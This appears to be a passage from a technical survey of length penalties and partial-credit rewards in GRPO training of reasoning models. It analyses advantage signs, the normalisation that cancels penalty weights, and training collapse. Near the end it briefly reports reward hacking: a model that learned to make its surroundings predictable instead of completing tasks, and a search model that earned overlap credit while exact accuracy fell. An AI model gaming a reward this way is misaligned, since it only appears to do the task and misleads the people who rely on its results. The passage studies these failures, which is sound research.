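The strength of the penalty matters more. The example uses Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 1, whereas the experiments in *DRPO* used values up to 0.4. With α = 0.4, the three correct answers would earn 0.89, 0.84 and 0.68, and all would have clearly positive advantages. When incorrect answers earn 0, a correct answer gets a negative advantage only if its reward is below the group's mean reward, which equals the average reward of the correct answers times the fraction of answers that are correct. With a moderate penalty, this happens mostly in groups where nearly every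 answer is correct.

Li and colleagues also score an example of such a group, with eight correct answers out of ten, under six published reward designs. Each design gives at least one correct answer a negative advantage, but the size varies widely. Arora and Zanette's reward gives −0.02 to a correct answer of 6,400 tokens. ShorterBetter gives the same answer −2.53, well below the −0.35 and −0.28 it gives the two wrong answers. HAPO, which compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far, gives negative advantages to six of the eight correct answers. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that, if correctness and the secondary terms are independent, a composite reward can give a correct output a negative advantage.

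### How DRPO changes the update

DRPO compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other. It starts from an earlier method called DisCO, which raises the average log-probability per token of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones, with most pressure on the incorrect answers the model finds most likely. DRPO adds a weight to each correct answer y:

$$\omega(y) = \frac{e^{\ell(y)/\beta}}{\text{average of } e^{\ell/\beta} \text{ over the correct answers}}, \qquad \ell(y) = 1 - \frac{|y|}{C}$$

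Here |y| is the answer's length, C is the maximum length, and β controls how strongly brevity counts. (The paper writes λ for β.) Li and colleagues derive the weights by finding the distribution over correct answers that maximizes the length reward minus a penalty for departing from the correct answers the model already gives. With C = 8,000 and β = 0.1, the three correct answers in their example get weights of about 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest counts for much less than the others, but the gradient still pushes its probability up.

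They trained three models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and 1,000 training steps. They also trained models under the same conditions using three rival methods (Arora and Zanette's, HAPO, and ALP, which penalises length more on easy problems), and tested released models from L1-Max, ShorterBetter and LASER-D.

DRPO had the best trade-off between accuracy and length at all three model sizes, averaged over four sets of problems. The 7-billion-parameter model cut its average length from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lost 2.6% of its accuracy. Arora and Zanette's method cut the length from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and lost 7.1% at its strongest setting. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter DRPO model cut its answers from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lost 1.1%. On logic puzzles, a model of the same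 size cut its answers by a third with no loss of accuracy.

DRPO's lead was less consistent on hard problems. Li and colleagues combined length and accuracy in one score that counts a relative loss of accuracy ten times as heavily as an equal relative saving in length. For the 8-billion-parameter models, DRPO's best average score was 0.297 and Arora and Zanette's was 0.251. On AIME problems alone, Arora and Zanette's method scored up to 0.39 and DRPO no more than 0.09. If negative advantages were the main cause of lost accuracy, it would be surprising that Arora and Zanette's method, which allows them, did better on the hardest problems.

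DRPO also differs from GRPO in how it treats incorrect answers and limits its updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an advantage's sign. Li and colleagues compared each method with its own version without a length reward, which removes some of this difference, but they did not test GRPO with the negative advantages on correct answers removed and nothing else changed.

### Is a negative advantage an error?

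A negative advantage on a correct answer is not by itself a mistake. For any fixed baseline b, the expected contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A designer could subtract nothing at all, so that the six answers kept their rewards of 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 and no number was negative. The expected update would be the same. GRPO's group mean includes the answer's own reward, which makes the expected update slightly smaller but doesn't turn it, provided each reward depends only on its own answer. (Dividing by the standard deviation is another matter, with its worst effects in uniform groups.)

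Suppose a softmax model chooses among those six answers with equal probability. An update makes the 4,000-token answer slightly less likely, the two shorter correct answers much more likely, and all three wrong answers less likely. Accuracy therefore rises, even though Li and colleagues use this example to show harmful learning. Before division by the standard deviation, the correct answers' rewards deviate from the mean by 0.475, 0.345 and −0.055, which sum to 0.765, compared with 1.5 under a binary reward. Accuracy therefore rises about half as fast as it would without the penalty, or 85% as fast after the division.

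If the wrong answers in a group earn 0 and the correct ones earn a positive reward, the advantages of the correct answers can't add up to less than zero, however much their rewards differ. An additive reward doesn't guarantee this, because short wrong answers can raise the group mean above the rewards of the correct ones.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) criticizes a related effect, which it calls the "Dilution of Length Baseline". Incorrect answers with zero reward lower the group average, so the penalty measures a correct answer against a length shorter than that of its correct peers. This also shifts the baseline, and it doesn't change the direction of the update in expectation.

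An experiment in *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the sign matters less than Li and colleagues believe. Fang's team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on correctness and on a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens, and calculated length advantages among correct answers only. Unlike DRPO, this gives overlong correct answers a negative length advantage whenever the group also contains shorter correct ones. Simply adding the two gradients still gave 66.0% accuracy with 2,400 tokens per answer, compared with 65.5% and 3,165 tokens before training. With ordinary GRPO on the combined reward, accuracy fell to 60.7%, though answers averaged only 1,568 tokens. Comparing correct answers with each other may well have helped, even though it didn't keep every correct answer's signal positive.

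The baseline argument assumes that an answer's reward doesn't depend on the other answers in the group, but Arora and Zanette's penalty compares each correct answer's length with the lengths of the other correct answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that with such rewards and more than two answers per group, GRPO's update need not be the gradient of any objective. In some cases, no adjustment of the reward's weight makes the update match the true gradient. So one can't assume that GRPO's errors average out with Arora and Zanette's penalty, the example that Li and colleagues chose.

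### What remains of the argument

The baseline argument concerns the average over many groups, but the gradient from a single group can still point the wrong way. Suppose the softmax model has probabilities of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, and a group of six contains five long correct proofs and one short correct proof. Correctness contributes nothing to the gradient because all six proofs are correct. The brevity term lowers the long proof's logit, raises the short proof's and leaves the wrong proof's unchanged. Because the long proof held most of the probability, the wrong proof becomes more likely at any positive λ, even though the model never sampled it.

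About 15% of this model's groups are entirely correct but contain proofs of both lengths. Groups with wrong proofs offset the damage on average as long as λ is below 5.2, but they may not in a particular step if each update uses few groups.

Because a model's answers share parameters, making one correct answer less likely also affects others. *BPPO* (2026) compared the gradients of sixteen answers to each GSM8K question, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and only the largest entries of each gradient. Gradients were much more similar between two correct answers to the same question than between answers to different questions. The similarity between correct and incorrect answers was low and negative. A penalty on a long correct answer will therefore tend to make other correct answers to the same question less likely too.

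But the same similarity means that reinforcing a short correct answer also helps other correct answers. With a gated reward, the correct answers' advantages add up to at least zero, so whatever their gradients have in common is either reinforced or left unchanged. Shared parameters therefore make a negative advantage on one correct answer less worrying on average.

Penalising incorrect answers can also lower the likelihood of correct ones, or barely raise it, as *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *ResRL* (2026) traces this to overlap between the gradients of correct and incorrect answers in the model's output layer. This effect occurs even without a secondary reward term, so it can't fully explain the harm done by a length penalty.

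The most convincing part of the original worry is that a negative advantage applies to the whole output, so it discourages the decisive step of a long correct proof along with the padding. If a shorter correct proof in the group contains the same step, the two updates partly cancel. *DaGRPO* (2025) describes this cancellation for reasoning patterns that occur in both positive and negative outputs, and argues that it can make a model unlearn valid patterns. Steps found only in the long proof have no opposing update. Some will be padding, but others may be checks that would have caught an error on a harder theorem.

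### Have researchers measured the conflict?

The inner-product test needs a separate gradient for each reward, and researchers have rarely published these for language models. Fang and colleagues did so for helpfulness and harmlessness, using all the parameters of their 4-billion-parameter model. They report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients and ranges from −1 to 1.

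When the gradients were simply added, the cosine between them averaged 0.69 in the first third of training, 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last, and no update had a conflict, meaning a negative inner product. Under the paper's method, which adjusts the balance between the gradients, the cosine fell to 0.27 in the last third and 19% of updates had a conflict. That method also scored higher on both rewards, so more conflict accompanied better results. Conflict may just become more common once a model has made the improvements that serve both aims.

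They did not report cosines for correctness and length, but their mathematics experiments provide indirect evidence. One version removes the part of the length gradient that opposes the correctness gradient, so the inner product of the two is never negative. It scored 66.15%, compared with 66.04% for plain addition, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. If the gradients had often conflicted badly, the correction should have made more difference. It did gain 1.2 points when they combined it with their adjustment for gradients that agree.

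Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct measurement in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and used gradients from its middle layers to adjust the rewards' weights. A reward gained weight when its gradient had a large inner product with the sum of all three gradients. For accuracy, this is exactly the inner-product test at equal weights.

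They published the weights rather than the inner products, but the sign of accuracy's inner product can be inferred from the weights. The weight on conciseness fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The three inner products add up to the squared length of the summed gradient, which can't be negative, so the largest can't be negative either. Since accuracy gained the most weight, its inner product must have been positive over training as a whole. An equal-weight update would therefore usually have raised accuracy, at least as measured in those layers. Sampling noise inflates these inner products somewhat, because each includes the square of its own gradient's noise.

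Lu and colleagues say conciseness works "orthogonally" to the other two rewards. They base this on how far apart models drifted when each trained on a single reward, which doesn't establish that the gradients were at right angles. With two other 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. Whether brevity conflicts with correctness therefore depends on the model. A conflict can also appear during training, once answers become shorter than the intermediate length at which Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy peaks.

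Other studies measure conflict in the advantages, which is easier. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as conflicted when one reward gives it a positive advantage and another a negative one. Such outputs appeared in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained to call software tools. The conflicts faded early in training in some models and lasted or peaked later in others. Discarding conflicted outputs raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the best rival method, but results varied by about 2 to 5 points between evaluation runs.

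Disagreement about an output is also much weaker evidence of harm than disagreement between gradients. In the softmax model with 40% accuracy, 30% of outputs are conflicted under the gated reward, because the long correct proof gets a positive advantage for correctness and a negative one for the bonus. Yet the two gradients agree, and the bonus raises accuracy. Discarding the conflicted outputs would remove three quarters of the correct proofs.

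*GPDPO* (2026) keeps some of the information that such filtering throws away by comparing pairs of outputs in which one is at least as good as the other on every reward. In one representative run, its average correctness reward late in training was 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO, which ignores the conflict, and 1.40 for GD²PO, which filters out conflicted outputs.

There is some theoretical reason to expect interference between different tasks to be mild. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so any gradient direction common to all the outputs cancels. But this cancellation does not prevent two rewards from ranking the same outputs in opposite orders.

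Even an accurate gradient measurement describes only the next small update. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a reward for intermediate steps that looked 1.56 times as efficient per update as rewarding only the final outcome. But in a separate comparison of 14 pairs of runs with the same number of updates, low-weight versions of that reward finished within 3 points of outcome-only training and did not beat it.

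## Why can even a small length penalty make training collapse?

Giving a length penalty a small weight λ doesn't guarantee a small effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When every response in a group gets the same correctness reward, only the penalty varies, so the division cancels λ and a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. The inner-product test, which implies that the penalty can't reverse the update below a certain λ, leaves out this division.

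### How the weight cancels

Suppose every output in a group is correct and earns 1 + λq, where q measures brevity. The mean reward is 1 + λq̄ and the standard deviation is λσ_q, where q̄ and σ_q are the mean and standard deviation of the brevity scores. The advantage is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{(1+\lambda q_i)-(1+\lambda\bar q)}{\lambda\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i-\bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

Suppose Lean accepts all six of a model's proofs, five of 200 tokens and one of 190. The shorter proof gets an advantage of +2.24 and the others get −0.45, whether λ is 1 or 0.01. A binary reward gives exactly these advantages when only one proof in six is correct, so GRPO reinforces saving ten tokens as strongly as finding the only successful proof of a hard theorem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives the same result for any group in which one reward is slightly higher than the rest.

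With an additive reward, the weight also cancels when every output is wrong.

In a mixed group, λ still works as intended because the gap between right and wrong answers sets the standard deviation of the rewards. If λ = 0.01 and brevity scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of one standard deviation in brevity changes the advantage by about 0.002 in a half-correct group and by 1 in an all-correct group, which is about 500 times as much.

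Groups in which every attempt is correct also become more common as the model improves. With 16 attempts per prompt, they make up 19% of groups at 90% accuracy and 72% at 98%. Under a composite reward, the model learns only to be brief from these groups. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proves that their longer-than-average answers get negative advantages at any positive penalty weight λ, so a smaller λ does not remove the problem that Li and colleagues described.

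Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the cancellation and note that it is limited by the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. If that constant is one millionth, λ is 0.01 and brevity is measured as a fraction of 8,192 tokens, the cancellation holds until the lengths are within about a token of each other. They also find that the penalty's weight still matters overall. In two GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the smaller penalty gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length, presumably because of the mixed groups.

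*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers. The results showed the expected pattern.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Weight 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
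| Weight 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

The damage was on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems where all-correct groups are common. Even the smaller weight lowered the score there by 11 points, and a penalty twenty times as large shortened the answers only slightly more. One of the penalised models, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, wrote a single line of faulty trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

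### Bounded advantages, unbounded sensitivity

The cancellation does not make any single advantage enormous. Let d be one output's reward minus the group mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other G − 1 deviations add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(G − 1). The variance of the whole group is then at least d²/(G − 1), which gives

$$|A_i| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of 16, the normalised advantage can be at most about 3.9 in size. An output reaches this limit when the others all have the same reward and its own is different, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows for a single correct answer among failures. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* notes that normalisation in this case keeps only the sign of the difference.

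The sensitivity to small differences in length has no such limit. In a uniform group where the reward falls steadily with length, one extra token changes an output's advantage by about

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma_\ell}\left(1-\frac{1+A_i^2}{G}\right)$$

where σ_ℓ is the standard deviation of the lengths in tokens. For an output of average length in a group of 16, the extra token costs about 0.001 when σ_ℓ is 1,000 and about 0.09 when σ_ℓ is 10.

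Without the division, the pressure to be brief would fade as the outputs became similar in length. The division makes the squared advantages in the group add up to G however small the differences are, so the pressure is just as strong after the model has removed the obvious padding, when further cuts are more likely to remove useful reasoning.

### Penalties on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to length penalties for wrong answers (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). They compared 11 reward designs using the same model (Qwen3-1.7B), about 15,000 mathematics problems, groups of 16 and 1,200 training steps. In the most controlled comparison, correct answers earned a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3, and a length term for wrong answers had a separate weight, β.

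They counted a run as collapsed when its reasoning on MATH-500 averaged fewer than 500 tokens and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. The table gives accuracy and average total tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
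| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

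All three runs with a positive β collapsed, even with β at one thirtieth of the bonus's weight. Across the whole study, Lee and colleagues report collapse in 8 out of 8 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in 1 out of 6 without. (These add up to 14, more than the 11 designs, so some may be repeat runs.)

There are two proposed explanations for the collapse. In the first, groups with both correct and wrong answers steadily push wrong answers to be shorter, and occasional groups with only wrong answers cause very large updates. The second explanation covers the collapse at β = 0. If correct answers become too similar in length, the brevity bonus starts to exaggerate the small differences that remain.

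This account is right that β cancels when every output is wrong, but the bound rules out Lee and colleagues' claim that the advantages diverge to infinity as the lengths converge. For two outputs whose lengths differ by Δℓ, they derive an advantage of |Δℓ|/(2σ_ℓ), then let σ_ℓ shrink to zero while holding Δℓ fixed. But for two outputs σ_ℓ is always half of |Δℓ|, so the advantage is always 1, as they state in their own proposition a few lines before they claim divergence.

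All-wrong groups are also rare unless the problems are hard. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model with 20% accuracy gets every answer wrong in only 2.8% of groups, and that at 70% accuracy 99.7% of groups are mixed. If the model did nearly as well on its training problems as on MATH-500, all-correct groups were far more common, and the brevity bonus acts at full strength in those groups.

### Which wrong answers lost reward?

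Under the printed formula, a wrong answer earns −β(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is its length and L is the limit of 8,192 tokens. This penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. With β = 0.1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns −0.088, while one of 7,000 tokens earns −0.015. The theoretical analysis instead uses a reward of −βℓ, which falls as length increases. In the appendix, the list of rewards repeats the printed formula, but the proof assumes a reward that falls with length. The paper links to no code, so it remains unclear which reward the model received.

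The results fit the printed formula better. Outputs were longer at larger β at steps 200, 400 and 600, and accuracy dropped later at each higher value of β. This pattern would arise if the term for wrong answers favoured length and delayed a collapse that had another cause. The most plausible cause is the brevity bonus for correct answers, which all five runs used, and four of them collapsed. But each positive β had only one run, so the order could easily be due to chance.

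The small number of runs also limits the comparison with β = 0, where one of two runs collapsed. If every run had a 50% chance of collapse regardless of β, three out of three runs would still collapse one time in eight.

The other designs are weaker evidence than the count of 8 out of 8 suggests. GRPO-LEAD collapsed even though it gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. ReCut also collapsed, although its formula divides −1 by the length of a wrong answer and so favours longer ones. Of the nine formulas the paper prints, only one clearly penalises longer wrong answers more, by subtracting 0.3ℓ/L from every reward. That run ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. Such a penalty may well be dangerous, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the main cause of collapse.

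### The adaptive remedy

Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers and adjusts it during training. It measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The bonus weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by more than two percentage points over the last 100 steps.

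After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 using 2,134 tokens per answer, 62% fewer than before training. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, accuracy stayed at 55.3% and length fell by 46%. The model lost accuracy only on level 5 of MATH-500, the hardest level, where it fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Ordinary GRPO with no length term had already shortened MATH-500 answers by 26% without lowering accuracy.

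It is less clear why the method works. Lowering the weight reduces the length pressure in mixed groups, but in all-correct groups the weight cancels out, so 0.5 and 0.01 have the same effect. The adaptive budget doesn't change this unless the formula gives the same bonus across some range of lengths. It may do so in practice. The printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number for any correct answer more than about 2% longer than the recent average, so the code must handle those answers differently. If it gives them all the same bonus, part of the length pressure disappears.

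Lee and colleagues also found that penalties with a fixed threshold were stable. They attribute this to the reward having no slope with respect to length, but policy gradients never use the reward's slope. A more plausible explanation is that the penalty stops favoring shorter outputs once every output is below the threshold. Two correct answers of 900 and 1,000 tokens then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no reward difference to enlarge.

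### Collapse with a penalty on correct answers only

A larger model collapsed even though only its correct answers were penalized for length. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way, giving every wrong answer a reward of 0. At an early checkpoint, answers were 45% shorter and average accuracy on five benchmarks was unchanged at 81.9%. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. By the end, answers were 90% shorter and average accuracy was 68.5%. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 74.1% to 32.1%, while the score on the easy GSM8K problems hardly changed.

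Uniform groups can't easily explain the start of this decline. Dai and colleagues chose training problems that the model solved in two to six out of eight attempts. Even at a success rate of six out of eight, all 16 answers in a group would be correct only 1% of the time. But their penalty itself divides differences in length by the standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, so it stays just as sensitive to small differences in mixed groups, where GRPO's own division would not amplify them.

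Their remedy applies the penalty only to the fifth of groups in each batch with the most correct answers. Training stayed stable for at least 100 steps, average accuracy reached 83.4%, and answers were 47% shorter. These are the groups in which λ is most likely to cancel, so the cancellation doesn't always cause collapse within 100 steps. Dai and colleagues found that penalising too many groups made accuracy hard to maintain, and that very easy training problems made answer length collapse quickly. The share of updates that reward only brevity may matter more than the strength of each update.

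### DLER and the case against the optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) offer a rival explanation in *DLER*. They argue that models lose accuracy because of how the algorithm optimises the reward, and that the choice of length penalty matters little. To test this, they used the simplest penalty, truncation, which cuts off every output at 4,000 tokens and gives 0 to any that hasn't finished. A correct answer within the limit earns 1 at any length, so the reward has no λ to cancel.

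Researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 outputs per problem. They found three causes of lost accuracy.

The first cause is noise in the advantages. When Liu and colleagues normalised by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 began to recover after about 100 steps. Accuracy under ordinary GRPO kept falling, and the batch-normalised model finished about 3% above it at a similar response length.

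Liu and colleagues' explanation for this is weaker than the result. They report that the average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. But GRPO's normalised advantages have a variance of 1 in every mixed group and 0 in every uniform one. If they measured normalised advantages, the increase shows only that more groups were mixed. Their proof that noise increases bias also has an error in its last step, where a factor that shrinks as noise increases appears as one that grows.

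Switching to batch normalisation also matters much less for a 0-or-1 reward than for a continuous one. A formula in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* implies that, when rewards are 0 or 1, group normalisation can scale one group of 16 containing both rewards at most about twice as strongly as another. With a continuous length term, this ratio has practically no limit. Batch normalisation would therefore help more with the rewards that Lee and colleagues tested, because it keeps the effect of a small λ small.

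The second cause is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and when it falls too far, the model stops trying alternatives. Like most versions of GRPO, the algorithm ignores the update for any token whose probability has changed by more than a set ratio. This affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. After Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy fell at first but later rose again.

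The third cause is uninformative groups, in which every output to a problem gets the same reward. Early in training, nearly half of the problems received a reward of 0 on all 16 outputs, mostly because the outputs were too long. Later, about 40% received a reward of 1 on all 16. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and draws new problems until the batch is full. Answers shortened quickly and then grew again to use more of the token limit, whereas without dynamic sampling they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

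Liu and colleagues say that easy problems made the model overfit to short answers. But the groups that dynamic sampling discards have zero advantages, so they can't directly train the model to give short answers. Dynamic sampling more likely helps by filling each update with problems the model sometimes fails.

With a continuous length penalty, dynamic sampling has to filter groups by correctness. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes DAPO, the algorithm that popularised dynamic sampling, as skipping groups whose standard deviation is zero. If this is the standard deviation of the total reward, a group whose answers are all correct but differ in length stays in the batch, and its advantages reflect only length. Chang and colleagues filter by correctness to remove these groups.

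### Did DLER recover the lost accuracy?

In Liu and colleagues' tests, answers became 77% shorter on average for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 69% shorter for the larger model. A variant with a tighter limit on easy problems shortened them by 80% and 73%. Both main models matched or exceeded their original accuracy on all five benchmarks. The larger one scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.4% before training, and its average answer length fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230.

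*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* retested the released models and found that the larger DLER model did worse than its starting model on the hardest problems, scoring 49.5% against 52.4% on AIME 2024 and 35.6% against 39.4% on AIME 2025. It did slightly better on two easier sets, and the smaller DLER model improved on all four. The starting model is also a lenient comparison, since training on correctness alone might have improved it. In the same tests, a model trained with ordinary GRPO and no length penalty scored 57.1% on AIME 2024.

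DLER's own results show another drawback, because the model's solutions seem to have become less varied as well as shorter. With four attempts per problem, the larger original model solved 77.8% of AIME 2024 problems at least once, whereas the DLER model solved 66.7%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to match the original's score with 16, although those 256 attempts took less than half the time.

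Still, Liu and colleagues have good evidence that the optimiser matters. When they applied the full recipe to three other length penalties, the results differed only in how they traded accuracy against length along roughly the same curve. One of these penalties, Laser, did better with the recipe than in its designers' released models, which were trained without it.

### An experiment that removes the division

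In both accounts, GRPO's normalisation within groups contributes to failure, and failure is associated with groups that carry little information about correctness. Lee and colleagues change only the reward, while Liu and colleagues change only the optimiser. They also studied different failures. Under truncation, ordinary GRPO lost accuracy gradually, and Lee and colleagues' theory predicts that a threshold penalty won't make training collapse.

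The closest thing to a decisive test used a different kind of task. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. The model earned 10 points for completing a task and could earn a small additional reward for predicting what it would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, differences in reward came mainly from the prediction reward.

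| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, normal division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, normal division, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |

With the division in place, the model learned to make its surroundings predictable and stopped completing tasks. It collapsed at weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, as expected from the cancellation. Removing only the division prevented the collapse. Normalising the two rewards separately, as in the GDPO method, also prevented it, but the success rate was only 31.2%.

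Wang also tried a random reward with the same variance, which the model could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but training did not collapse. Enlarged noise therefore does harm by itself, but a complete collapse may also require a reward that the model can raise without doing the task. A reward for brevity is one example, since any model can stop early. Removing the division after a collapse left success at zero.

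Most of these results come from single runs, and Wang's algorithm normalised over individual steps instead of whole attempts, so length penalties may not behave the same way. A direct test would train the same model separately with each of two rewards, either a brevity bonus for correct answers only, or that bonus plus a penalty that grows with the length of wrong answers. It would run each reward with three versions of the optimiser: standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, and standard GRPO with DLER's higher limit on probability changes.

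If penalties on wrong answers are the main cause, the second reward should collapse much more often than the first under standard GRPO. If the division is the main cause, removing it should prevent collapse with both rewards and make λ matter again in uniform groups. If lost entropy is the main cause, the higher limit should help even with the division in place. Five runs of each combination would distinguish a 50% risk of collapse from near certainty fairly well, since at a 50% risk all five would collapse only 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues report 48 GPU-hours per run, so the whole experiment would take 1,440 GPU-hours, less than three times what their 11 reported runs used.

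## Does credit for partial success help a model learn or hold it back?

When every attempt at a problem fails, a binary reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A progress term, such as the fraction of unit tests a program passes, provides a signal by ranking the failures. But the model may learn to earn partial credit without ever solving the problem. Whether the term helps or holds the model back depends heavily on what the model could do before training.

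### When no attempt succeeds

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all 16 attempts in a group 18.5% of the time, according to *I-SDPO* (2026). That share can be higher when success is uneven across problems. A model that solves half of its training problems 20% of the time and the other half never also averages 10%, but all 16 attempts fail in 51% of its groups.

Small models often start out earning no reward on most attempts. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 83% of the programs that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for a set of short coding problems earned a reward of zero. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that the initial success rate matters. After 1,000 training steps with a binary reward, a model that solves puzzles by generating video had improved from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree,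 a puzzle about joining coloured dots.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) argues for continuous rewards, drawing on training runs that used one or a few GPUs. Verma compares a binary reward to a cliff and a continuous one to a ramp, because a continuous reward can score one wrong answer higher than another. Verma's first serious run earned zero reward for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. A later run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. About 70% of its steps had zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the mean reward in the other steps was 0.48.

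Verma's best example of a ramp is a task where the model draws a box around an object described in the prompt. The reward is the area where the model's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The reward rose from 0.321 to 0.881 in 44 steps and was 0.790 at the end of the run.

These runs show that sparse rewards are a problem, but they are weak evidence that partial credit solves it, because none of them compares a binary and a continuous reward on the same task. Verma fixed the 156-step failure by choosing easier problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model learned from a binary reward. Even the overlap reward doesn't distinguish between boxes that miss the object completely, since they all score zero. It works well partly because a model can hardly raise it without locating the object better. Verma also reports a continuous reward without this property. A model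 that answered questions by searching earned credit for words shared with the correct answer, and its reward held at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Why a common output can beat a better one

A continuous reward gives the update a direction, but the direction may not lead to full success. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out where the probability goes. They consider a model with one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. In the simplest case, training follows the exact gradient and each output has its own logit, which changes, as in the three-output model above, at a rate equal to the output's probability π(y) times its advantage A(y). This product is the output's pull. An excellent output that the model rarely writes can have a weaker pull than a mediocre one that it writes often. Since probabilities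 must add up to 1, the change in an output's probability depends on how its pull compares with the average:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\left[\pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2 A(z)\right]$$

An output whose pull is positive but below average loses probability.

Shang and colleagues simulated a model with five possible outputs. The best output gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8, and three bad ones get −1. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 50%, the best with 5%, 10% or 15%, and the bad outputs share the rest. The formulas give the following values at the first step.

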